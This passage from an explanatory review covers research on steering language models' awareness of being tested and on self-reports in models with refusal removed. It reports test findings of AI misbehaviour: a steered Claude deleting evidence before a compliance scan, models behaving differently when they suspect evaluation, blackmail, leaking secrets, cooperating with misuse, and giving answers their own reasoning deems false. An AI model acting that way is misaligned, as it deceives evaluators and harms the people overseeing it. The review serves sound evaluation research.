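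*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* describes linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations that separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The probes also classified current safety tests as tests, which suggests that the model represents these tests as artificial.

A model can recognise a test without saying so, which researchers call unverbalised awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test, and the detection rate was 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5 and 45.5 percent for Opus 4.6. But the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent.

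Anthropic used a tool that summarises activations in ordinary language to look for unverbalised awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos Preview. In its automated alignment tests, 7.6 percent of the model's turns showed awareness, mostly unverbalised, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. In real coding sessions at the company, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed any awareness.

Awareness of being tested doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues describe earlier work in which models that mention being tested often score as safer, but adding or removing such remarks in the written reasoning of open models changed their answers only slightly, if at all. Steering might have a larger effect, because it can also act on awareness that the model doesn't write down. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports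 that steering test awareness can change how readily open models comply with harmful requests. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the size and direction of the effect vary by model.

### Anthropic's experiments with Claude

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports steering the model against two kinds of direction in its activations during honeypots, which are invented scenarios that seem to let it misbehave unnoticed. Some directions were differences between the activations for paired statements, such as one that introduces a scenario as fictional and one that introduces it as real. Others were features, which an automated method finds by splitting activations into many components that are each active on few inputs. One feature was active on fake or suspicious content.

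In one honeypot, Claude plays a company's assistant that has been sharing confidential techniques with students and could delete the evidence before a compliance scan. The original model emphatically refused to delete it. When Anthropic steered the model away from "testing" and towards "conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The original model's reply had not mentioned a test, so any awareness that contributed to its refusal was unverbalised. But the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, whereas unsteered models usually do when they misbehave in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning.

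Suppressing the directions consistently made the model mention tests less often, but only some of them made it misbehave more. On the honeypots, the steered final model never misbehaved more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate was about 11 percent. A version from earlier in training was more sensitive to steering and sometimes exceeded that rate. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered final model always mentioned being tested and never misbehaved. With steering, it misbehaved in one to a few cases, a few percent at most, compared with more than 40 percent for Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero with steering.

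Anthropic also tried steering in longer automated audits, in which another model invents scenarios and plays the other parts. The strongest directions increased misbehaviour significantly more than random features did at the same strength. Most of the increase came from passive compliance with harmful instructions, and the steered models did not start pursuing harmful goals of their own.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the differences between vectors. Some directions may affect whether the model recognises a test, while others may affect only whether it talks about it. Alternatively, a vector may combine awareness with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing one also suppresses the other. Anthropic considers the second explanation less likely because the paired statements don't refer to good or bad conduct. This is only mildly reassuring, because the surveys of steering found that a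 vector's name and source are poor predictors of its side effects.

One analysis in the same system card avoids the problem because it involved no edit. Anthropic took an earlier version of the model, sampled ten responses to each of 100 honeypots, and measured how active the awareness features were. Among responses that didn't mention a test, activity in these features predicted good behaviour slightly better than chance. This suggests that awareness has some influence on the unedited model's behaviour, though it explains little of the variation.

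The February 2026 experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 had better controls. Anthropic made four vectors from paired prompts. Two used sets of system prompts that described either an evaluation or ordinary use. The third contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one, and the fourth contrasted an assistant being tested in a simulated conversation with an assistant simply talking to a user. Anthropic scaled the vectors relative to the typical size of the model's activations and subtracted them at roughly the highest strength that produced almost no degenerate text. It made control vectors the same way from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

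In the automated audits, the testing-versus-conversation vector caused a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour, while the other awareness vectors and the controls had substantially smaller effects. The model steered with this vector showed misaligned behaviour more often than unsteered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The largest increases were in helping users with misuse and following harmful system prompts. Anthropic describes the overall result as "modest increases" in certain forms of misaligned behaviour.

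Most other measures hardly changed. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, sycophancy and cooperation with deceiving a user all stayed near zero. Anthropic also tested capability with two sets of multiple-choice questions on practical biology. Neither suppressing awareness nor suppressing refusal significantly changed either score. This gives no sign that the model had been hiding biological knowledge. It also suggests that steering did no major damage, but short multiple-choice questions would probably not reveal a loss of judgement.

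The steered model may still have suspected it was being tested when it declined to blackmail anyone. Anthropic checked this with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle read the activations at 50 random tokens in each blackmail transcript, and Anthropic counted the transcript as aware if any reading suggested awareness. Steering nearly eliminated written mentions of a test. It also substantially reduced unverbalised awareness, though the rate remained fairly high.

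That remaining rate is hard to interpret because any of the oracle's 50 readings of a transcript could be a false positive. If the oracle wrongly detected awareness at 2 percent of tokens, independently, it would count 64 percent of unaware transcripts as aware. The drop after steering is therefore more informative than the remaining rate.

Anthropic gives two interpretations of the increased cooperation with misuse. One is that Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in deployment than its tests suggest. The other is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would make the same check on a real criminal's request. Steering would then remove a defence that the deployed model still has. The low rate of test awareness in Mythos Preview's coding sessions doesn't show which interpretation is right, because ordinary coding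 work contains little misuse.

In April 2026, Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview with three new vectors, which represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Suppressing any of the three moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse, though the rate stayed below those of unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The third vector may represent deceit as well as awareness, because its prompts depict an agent that fakes good behaviour.

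By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Much of the public evidence on leading commercial models comes from Anthropic. Pan reviewed recent system cards and found little about evaluation awareness in those for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Unrelated vectors that change blackmail rates

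A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using a scenario in which the model can resort to blackmail. The details here come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post, so they are less certain than the team's own figures.

One control vector came from two sentences about placing a book on the bottom or top shelf. Steering GLM-5 towards the bottom shelf typically led it to commit blackmail, while steering it towards the top shelf led it to say frequently that it was being tested, and it did not commit blackmail. This vector had about as large an effect as one made from evaluation and deployment prompts. The team monitored scores in mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not badly damaged the model.

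The book vector's two directions had opposite effects, so it did more than add noise. It may have worked partly through evaluation awareness, since one direction made the model mention tests more often. But nothing about bookshelves explains an effect on blackmail, so a researcher can't assume that a targeted vector works for the reason suggested by the sentences used to build it.

The way researchers scale vectors may partly explain this. In an invented example, a pair of prompts about testing produces activations that differ by 20 units, while the two bookshelf sentences produce activations that differ by only 2. The testing vector has a component of 4 units along a direction that affects blackmail, and the bookshelf vector happens to have a component of 0.5. If a researcher scales both vectors to 10 units, the testing vector shrinks by half and the bookshelf vector grows fivefold. Their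 components along that direction become 2 and 2.5, so the bookshelf vector, though meant as a control, affects blackmail more than the testing vector does. Scaling can therefore turn a trivial difference between two sentences into a strong intervention.

The controls for Opus 4.6 had much smaller effects than the strongest awareness vector, so the GLM-5 result doesn't refute Anthropic's findings. But it makes the number of controls important. If a targeted vector were no different in kind from n controls, it would still have the largest effect with probability 1/(n + 1). That probability is 25 percent with three controls and 5 percent with 19. Trying several targeted vectors makes a misleading result more likely. With four targeted vectors and four equivalent controls, a targeted vector would have the largest effect half the time.

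Anthropic tested four targeted vectors and "several" controls on Opus 4.6, and only one targeted vector stood out. The Mythos Preview result is more persuasive because all three targeted vectors had a consistent effect. If there were three controls and none of the vectors had a special effect, all three targeted vectors would rank above all three controls only one time in 20.

GLM-5's behaviour also did not always change steadily as the steering strength increased. A single vector could make the model mention tests less often and also misbehave less in the responses that didn't mention a test. Fewer mentions of testing are therefore weak evidence that the steered model now acts as it would in deployment.

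The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments are probably detecting a real effect of awareness, but advises caution about safety claims based on steering. It also tried vectors that change what the model thinks a test is for, for example from measuring safety to measuring capability. Early results suggested these were at least as effective as vectors that suppress awareness itself.

### Models with a known deployment behaviour

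Evaluators usually don't know how the original model would behave in the same situation if it didn't suspect a test, so they can't check whether the steered model behaves the same way. A model organism, which is a model trained to have a known trait, solves this problem. Researchers can train it to behave one way in tests and another way in deployment, then check whether steering it during a test produces the deployment behaviour.

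In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents that described it as writing type hints during evaluation but not during deployment. Type hints are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of data each part expects. The model also learned to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a sign of a test. Steering the model towards deployment reduced its use of type hints even when this sign was present. The researchers had made the steering vector from the model as it was before this training, so the vector couldn't contain the new habit.

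This is the best direct evidence that steering can recover a known deployment behaviour. However, the model only had to leave out optional notes, and a model disturbed by steering might write simpler code and leave them out too. The evidence would be stronger if the model added a particular comment in deployment and never in tests, because general disturbance would be unlikely to produce that comment.

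Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They taught it the rule with about 164,000 invented documents, then trained it on transcripts edited to remove discussion of the test. Unlike Hua and colleagues' model, this one infers from ordinary cues, such as exam-style questions, that it is being tested.

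The researchers then tried to control the symbol by adding a sentence to the system prompt and, separately, by steering with a vector from Hua and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the symbol. HarmBench contains harmful requests, EvalAwareBench contains prompts designed to study whether models recognize tests, and WildChat contains real conversations.

| Material | No statement | Told it is not an evaluation | Told it is deployed | Steered towards deployment |
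|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 0.5 | 97.9 | 79.1 |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| HarmBench | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| WildChat | 14.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that prompts worked better than vectors. This was true of the most effective prompt, which told the model that it was not being evaluated and almost eliminated the symbol everywhere. But on all 14 sets of material they compared, the vector worked better than telling the model that it was deployed. They point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so the model may have accepted the statement and continued to treat exam questions as a test.

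Steering had the least effect on MMLU, where the cues were strongest. Nine in ten answers still had the symbol, so an evaluator using this vector would mostly have observed the model's test behaviour. Steering in the other direction was also weaker than prompting. On HarmBench, telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate from 5.0 to 94.3 percent, while steering raised it to 40.8 percent.

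Prompting may have an unfair advantage in this model organism. The model learned an explicit rule from its training documents linking evaluation to the symbol, so a prompt saying it is not being evaluated could stop it from using the symbol without changing how it interprets the task. A model whose suspicions developed naturally might not believe the prompt, and could even take it as a sign of a test.

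The same vector was also a poor detector. Donnelly and colleagues used it to predict which answers would contain the symbol, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the point where the probes worked best, its median score across four sets of material was 0.485. A vector made from explicit statements about testing can change a model's behaviour without tracking the model's own awareness of being tested, so a low reading along that vector doesn't prove to an evaluator that the awareness has gone.

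Trained examples like these may be easier to steer than natural ones. Training on a narrow topic can leave unusually strong traces in a model's activations, and a single learned rule is a simpler target than a tendency that developed over many kinds of training. The § model also covers only part of the problem, because it responds to the format of a question but hardly at all to signs that a request is meant to probe its intentions. In blackmail-type scenarios, it produced the symbol in 0.2 percent of answers, and in only 0.4 percent even when told it was being evaluated. Success with a model organism shows that steering can work, but it is little evidence of whether steering works in the scenarios where Anthropic and the UK team used it.

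### Steering a model's assumptions about the grader

Alignment scores can also change when steering alters the kind of test the model seems to be in. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a post from September 2026, describes a steering vector for Qwen3.6-27B built from 270 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair stated that a script would check the answer, and the other that a person would evaluate it.

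Steering towards automated grading made the model more likely to choose violent actions in test scenarios and in a text adventure game, and it lowered TruthfulQA scores. In some cases, the model reasoned that the expected answer on a trivia test was probably the popular misconception, then gave an answer that its own reasoning treated as false. But the same steering made the model less likely to deceive or manipulate characters in the adventure game, so alignment didn't decline on every measure. Steering in either direction slightly lowered accuracy on competition mathematics.

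A reader pointed out that the prompts changed both who graded the answer and whether the grader looked for correctness or general quality at the same time. The reader made a similar vector for each difference, removed the overlap between them, and steered with each separately and with a random vector of the same size. The table gives the results of steering equally strongly in both directions, first away from automated grading or correctness and then towards it. For the random vector, the two directions are arbitrary. The first two columns are misconduct rates and the last is accuracy, all as percentages.

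| Vector | Causing a death | Leaking secrets | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 / 84 | 34 / 92 | 88.1 / 79.6 |
| Type of grader only | 32 / 74 | 82 / 90 | 87.6 / 83.2 |
| Grading criterion only | 22 / 92 | 38 / 92 | 86.3 / 82.5 |
| Random | 54 / 36 | 94 / 48 | 85.3 / 85.7 |

Much of the effect on misconduct evidently came from the grading criterion, which the vector's name doesn't mention. More worryingly, reversing the random vector changed the rate of leaking by 46 points, compared with 58 for the original vector. All the misconduct figures are multiples of 2 percent, which suggests about 50 runs each. With that many runs, chance alone would rarely produce a difference above 20 points. Yet the random vector barely affected TruthfulQA. Some scenarios seem sensitive to almost any edit, and a control that leaves benchmark scores unchanged isn't enough to validate a result about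 blackmail. Evaluators therefore need controls for each test they use.

For comparison, the researchers in the post also made a vector from prompts that promised a human grader and prompts that didn't mention grading. Steering away from the human grader did not increase misconduct in the scenarios. They concluded that the original effect came mainly from moving towards automated grading, not from moving away from human judgement. One of them suspects that the model has learned reflexes tied to automated checks and doesn't reason much about the grader. If so, a vector can change the model's behaviour without changing anything that deserves to be called a belief about the situation.

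These findings also make null results harder to interpret. In the reader's comparison, a vector contrasting benchmarks with the real world had a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the automated-grading vector. Steering this model away from benchmarks would also steer it somewhat away from automated grading, and steering away from automated grading reduced misconduct. If losing its awareness of a test made the model behave worse, the two effects could cancel. This could explain why the self-preservation score described at the start held steady in a model steered against awareness.

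### Three readings of a rise in misbehaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of test runs, and in 8 percent after an evaluator suppresses its awareness of being tested. The edit may have revealed a hidden tendency, in which case the original model would misbehave 8 percent of the time in a real situation of the same kind. Or the edit may have created the tendency, for example because the steering vector also reduced the model's caution about harmful requests. The rise may also come from disturbing the model's activations in general, in which case many unrelated vectors would have caused it too.

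Unrelated vectors can test whether the targeted vector's effect comes from general disturbance to the model. The test should use at least 19 of them, in both directions, on the same scenarios, and they should change the model's output probabilities about as much as the targeted vector does. If the targeted vector's effect lies well outside the range of theirs, disturbance is an unlikely explanation. Vectors for related traits, such as compliance or suspicion of misuse, can help show whether the effect is specific to awareness of being tested.

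None of these controls can distinguish a hidden tendency from one that the edit created. Telling them apart requires a version of the scenario realistic enough that the original model doesn't suspect a test. If the vector only removes awareness of being tested, applying it in that version should not change the model's behaviour. The table shows the rates of misbehaviour, in percent, that we would expect if each reading were the whole explanation.

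| Reading | Original, test | Steered, test | Unrelated vector, test | Original, realistic | Steered, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tendency | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Created tendency | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| General disturbance | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

Real results could be mixed. If the original misbehaved in 5 percent of realistic runs, its own tendency would account for about half of the six-point rise in the test. The evaluator would also need to measure awareness in the realistic version. If real misuse attempts make the model suspect a test, as Anthropic thinks possible, the original's rate would stay at 2 percent because the same suspicion would limit misbehavior in deployment. Steering would then overstate the danger even if the vector removed only awareness.

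In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the controls had smaller effects, which suggests that general disturbance doesn't fully explain the results. But Anthropic measured the steered models' behaviour only in tests, so the extra cooperation with misuse could have been hidden in the original models or created by the steering. For GLM-5, general disturbance could still be the whole explanation.

An evaluator with a convincingly realistic scenario doesn't need steering, because they can run the original model in it. They can still use the scenario to check a steering vector against the original's behaviour. A vector that passes this check in several such scenarios would be more credible in others that can't be made realistic, such as those involving a catastrophe. Suitable pairs of scenarios may not be hard to find. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depends more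 on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario is, and that removing instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. An evaluator could run the original with and without those instructions, then check whether steering against awareness changes behaviour in the same way.

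## Experiments on self-report in edited models

Researchers also use edited models to learn how the originals work. Studies of self-report, which test whether a model can accurately describe its own internal state, show how hard that can be. Removing refusal greatly changes the results, making models report more about themselves in one kind of test and making their reports worthless in another.

### Asking a model about an injected concept

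A model may invent its description of its own workings, since its training text is full of people describing theirs. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore devised concept injection, a test with a known right answer. To make a vector for "bread", researchers typically record the model's activations on a request to talk about bread and subtract its average activations on similar requests about other words. They then add this vector to the model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. In control trials, they ask the same question without injecting anything.

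The model's yes-or-no answer about whether its activations were changed is more informative than the concept it names. A bread vector makes a model more likely to write about bread, so the word may appear even if the model has not detected the change. The concept of bread should not make the model report that someone has interfered with its activations.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the best settings. Some older Claude models tended to refuse the task, and their helpful-only versions did better, so refusal training may hide an ability the models already have.

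### What changed after refusal removal

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026) tested this possibility by removing the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B. The table gives the results as percentages of trials.

| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 10.8 | 63.8 |
| Detected it and named the concept | 4.6 | 24.1 |
| Reported an injection when there was none | 0.0 | 7.3 |

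The paper concludes that the original model had much more of this ability than it showed. On this account, training taught the model to deny having thoughts or internal states, and removing refusal also removed this denial.

The last row shows the false alarms, which are needed to interpret the other rows. The base model, before any training as an assistant, reported an injection in about 42 percent of trials whether or not there was one, so its reports carried no information about injections.

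The comparison also depends on the strength of the injection. The edited model became incoherent at higher strengths, so the researchers compared the two models at half the original's best strength. At its best strength, the original detected 38.2 percent of injections. If each model is tested at a strength that suits it, the edit raises detection from that level to about 64 percent, a much smaller increase than the one in the table.

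### Sensitivity and willingness to say yes

A model can detect more injections either because it distinguishes them better from control trials or because it answers yes more readily. Signal-detection theory separates the two. It assumes that the model has some amount of internal evidence for an injection on each trial, and answers yes when this evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows a bell curve across trials, and an injection shifts the whole curve towards higher values. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is the model's sensitivity, d′. Lowering the threshold produces more detections and more false alarms, but leaves d′ unchanged.

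The formula is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of injections detected, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z is 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent. A cautious model that detects 50 percent of injections with 16 percent false alarms has a d′ of 1. So does a less cautious one that detects 84 percent with 50 percent false alarms.

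The following calculation uses only the rates published in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and does not appear in the paper. For the edited model, d′ is z(0.638) − z(0.073) = 0.35 + 1.45, or about 1.8. For the original model, d′ is not finite if the false-alarm rate is exactly zero. However, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a small true rate, and d′ depends heavily on that true rate.

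| True false-alarm rate of the original | Its sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 2.5 |
| 0.1 percent | 1.85 |
| 1 percent | 1.1 |
| 3 percent | 0.6 |

If the true rate is about 0.1 percent, the two models are equally sensitive and the edit only made the model more willing to say yes. If it is 1 percent, the edit also raised sensitivity, from 1.1 to 1.8. The published rates alone are not enough to tell which is correct.

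If the edit changed only the model's willingness to report injections, that would support the paper's conclusion, because the original would have been just as able to tell the trials apart but would have said so less often. The edited model would then be a faithful proxy for the original's sensitivity, though not for its answers. A rise in sensitivity would be harder to interpret, because the edit might have unblocked a signal the original already had or given the model a new way to detect injections.

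The calculation assumes that injections shift the bell curve without widening it. This is doubtful because some concepts are much easier to detect than others. At the higher strength, the original model detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90 percent of the time and never detected 63 of them. If the curve for injections were 1.5 times as wide as the one for control trials, a change in willingness could explain the results only if the original's false-alarm rate were about 0.006 percent. A rise in sensitivity would then be the more likely explanation.

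A graded measure would avoid much of this uncertainty. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model gave the same answer in every scorable trial when asked whether anything had changed, but its stated confidence distinguished real interventions from sham ones with a score of 0.647, where guessing would score 0.5. For Gemma, researchers could record the probability of "yes" on every trial and compare the two models' detection rates at each false-alarm rate.

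### How well the false-alarm rate is known

If a model gives no false alarms in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its true false alarm rate is roughly 3/n. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used 100 injection trials per concept, but does not report how many control trials were used to measure Gemma's false alarm rate of zero. With 100 control trials, the limit would be 3 percent. With 50,000, which would match the number of injection trials for 500 concepts, the limit would be 0.006 percent, and the original would be more sensitive than the edited model. It would take about 2,600 control trials without a false alarm to show that the original is at least as sensitive.

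The control prompts differ only in the trial number, which ran from 1 to 10. The finding of zero false alarms therefore covers only ten nearly identical prompts, and repeating them would help only to a limited extent. Some numbers outside that range cause false alarms. With "Trial 30", for example, the model reliably claims to detect a thought about apples.

Other studies have similar limitations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found no false alarms in 30 control trials of a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters or in 50 trials of a Llama model with 405 billion, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10 and 6 percent. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports three false alarms in 972 trials, which puts the true rate between about 0.06 and 0.9 percent. Even within that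 narrow range, a model that detected 10.8 percent of injections could have a d′ from 1.1 to 2.0.

Even precise rates could mislead, because an injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hahami and colleagues had earlier traced part of this kind of detection to a general shift towards "yes". A model with such a bias would have a high d′ without having noticed anything about itself.

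Lederman and Mahowald tested for this bias with questions whose answer should be no. They found little of it on simple factual questions, but more on questions that resembled the original one. In one setting, the injected Qwen model said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it gave either of these answers, so the bias explains only part of its detections in that setting. Asking the edited Gemma model the same questions would show whether removing refusal had increased the bias.

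### Agreement between different interventions

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* repeated the refusal edit in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. At the best setting for each model, the edit widened the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates by at least 14.6 points. Removing a random direction mostly did not help. However, each setting had only ten control trials, so even with no false alarms in those trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26 percent. Choosing the best of many settings also exaggerates the gain.

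Repeating one kind of edit can't rule out a side effect that occurs every time, so evidence from different methods is more useful. The researchers also trained five unedited models on about 1,000 pairs of replies, teaching them to prefer replies that affirmed some form of internal state over replies that denied it. Detection rose in most models while false alarms stayed near zero. Training them to prefer an emotional tone also raised detection, but false alarms rose sharply, and training them to express uncertainty had no effect. The improvement therefore depended on affirming internal states rather than on a more expressive style.

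The researchers also tried adding a constant vector, which they had trained on 400 concepts with the correct answers. On 100 new concepts, it raised Gemma's detection rate by 74.7 points without causing false alarms. This is weaker evidence of a hidden ability, because the training rewarded the behaviour the test measures. The vector also contained a general push towards "yes" and harmed other kinds of self-report. When a hint changed the model's answer to an MMLU question, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 21.5 percent of cases, down from 37.5 percent.

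Changing the prompt can improve a model's detection of injected concepts without any training or refusal removal. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the first part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probabilities were 39.9 and 0.8 percent. If these probabilities are treated as rates, d′ rises from 0.1 to about 2.2, which is too much for a greater willingness to say "yes" to explain alone.

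Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that a strong signal for "yes" appeared in the later layers and weakened just before the output. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models denied an injection. Both results suggest that unedited models can contain evidence of an injection that they don't report. But the prompt's effect doesn't generalise to every model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

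A result is more likely to hold for the original model when several methods agree on it, because each method has its own side effects. Suppose refusal removal, preference training and a new prompt each had a 30 percent chance of producing a misleading rise in detection. If the causes were independent, all three would mislead only 2.7 percent of the time. They are not fully independent, since all three may make a model more willing to say that it has internal states. Their agreement is therefore better evidence against accidental damage from the edit than against a shared bias towards answering "yes".

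In another experiment, removing a model's trained denial of feelings changed its self-reports without making them more accurate. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected a direction associated with pain into Llama and Qwen models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. A linear probe could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly, but the models hardly ever named the pain. Ferrara also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with added weights that remove the denial. This model more often reported a "non-emotional push", but it did so even when nothing had been injected, and it still did not name the pain.

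That result doesn't contradict the Gemma experiment, because Ferrara used different models and a different task, and removed the denial by training instead of ablation. But it shows that something other than a trained denial may keep a model from reporting information it holds. Further training on the reporting task did teach the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to identify the injected state in every new task, even though the text gave them no clue.

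### Checking the mechanism in both models

Even if an edited model behaves like the original, it may detect injections in a different way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* addresses this question by tracing how detection works in Gemma. In the original model, a group of features called gates promotes the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many other features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to say yes. When the researchers reset the leading gates to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

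The edited model has the same gates as the original, and injections suppress them in the same way. The same late part of the network has the largest effect on detection in both the edited and original models. The base model does not show this pattern. This is good evidence that the edit preserved the central mechanism, so findings about the gates in the edited model are likely to hold for the original.

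The evidence carriers match less closely. Some track detection less well in the edited model, and the researchers suggest that the edited model may use sources of evidence that the original doesn't, so findings about which features supply the evidence may not transfer to the original. The researchers also identified features in both models with a tool trained on the original, which could miss any features that the edit created.

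Zou and colleagues studied three unedited models, so their results didn't need to transfer from edited models to the originals. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model for the position, or "none" if nothing had changed. A general bias towards "yes" can't help a model choose between ten positions. The models identified the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for guessing. However, Zou and colleagues had selected concepts that the models located well.

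They also found small groups of attention heads, components of the attention step, that control whether a model reports a change at all. Blocking these heads suppressed the reports even when other heads supplied the location. The original models therefore contain some kind of gate between having information about an injection and reporting it. This gate may differ from the ones in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which found its gates in the token-by-token steps and found no single attention head that mattered much.

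### When refusal removal destroys a self-report

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (June 2026), Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim tested whether models can tell when someone else has written part of their reply. For each of 1,085 harmful requests, the researchers obtained one ordinary reply and one that began with words they had supplied. They then asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" A model that recognises its own words should say it meant the ordinary replies more often than the manipulated ones. The researchers call the difference between the two rates the recognition gap.

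The table shows this gap, in percentage points, before and after removing the refusal direction. The last column gives the average gap after removing each of ten random directions instead.

| Model | Original | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
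| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

Removing refusal nearly eliminated the gap in all five models. A sixth, Qwen3-32B, had almost no gap on the full set of requests even before the edit. In Llama, the share of manipulated replies that the model claimed as its own rose from 28.6 to 60.6 percent, which was also the rate for ordinary replies. By the same calculation as before, d′ fell from 0.7 to zero. A change in willingness can't explain this drop, because the edited model's answers no longer distinguished the two kinds of reply.

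Part of the effect isn't specific to refusal, because the random directions also narrowed the gap considerably in four of the five models. In Qwen3-14B, they narrowed it as much as the refusal direction did. The gap persisted with all ten random directions only in Gemma-3-27B. Comparing the original only with the refusal edit would therefore have overstated how much of the recognition depends on refusal.

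When Nguyen and colleagues inserted harmless words on an unrelated subject, the two Qwen models in the table claimed those replies about as often as their own. This suggests that the Qwen models had been disowning harmful content rather than recognising that someone else had supplied the words, which would explain why refusal matters here. Both Gemma models disowned even the harmless insertions, so their answers reflected more than a reaction to harm.

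Removing refusal from Gemma 3 27B had opposite effects on its self-reports in the concept-injection and recognition studies. Each team made its own edit, so differences between the edits may partly explain this. Even so, the edited model cannot be described as simply more or less aware of itself. Someone who studied only Nguyen and colleagues' edited version would conclude that Gemma can hardly distinguish its own words from inserted ones, although the original can to some extent.

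This loss did not show up in general knowledge tests. Nguyen and colleagues tested six models on 1,000 MMLU questions before and after refusal removal, and the largest change was 2.1 points. The edited Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B scored within 0.2 points of their originals, even though their KL divergences on harmless prompts were 1.8 and 0.7, far above the limit of 0.1 used in other studies.
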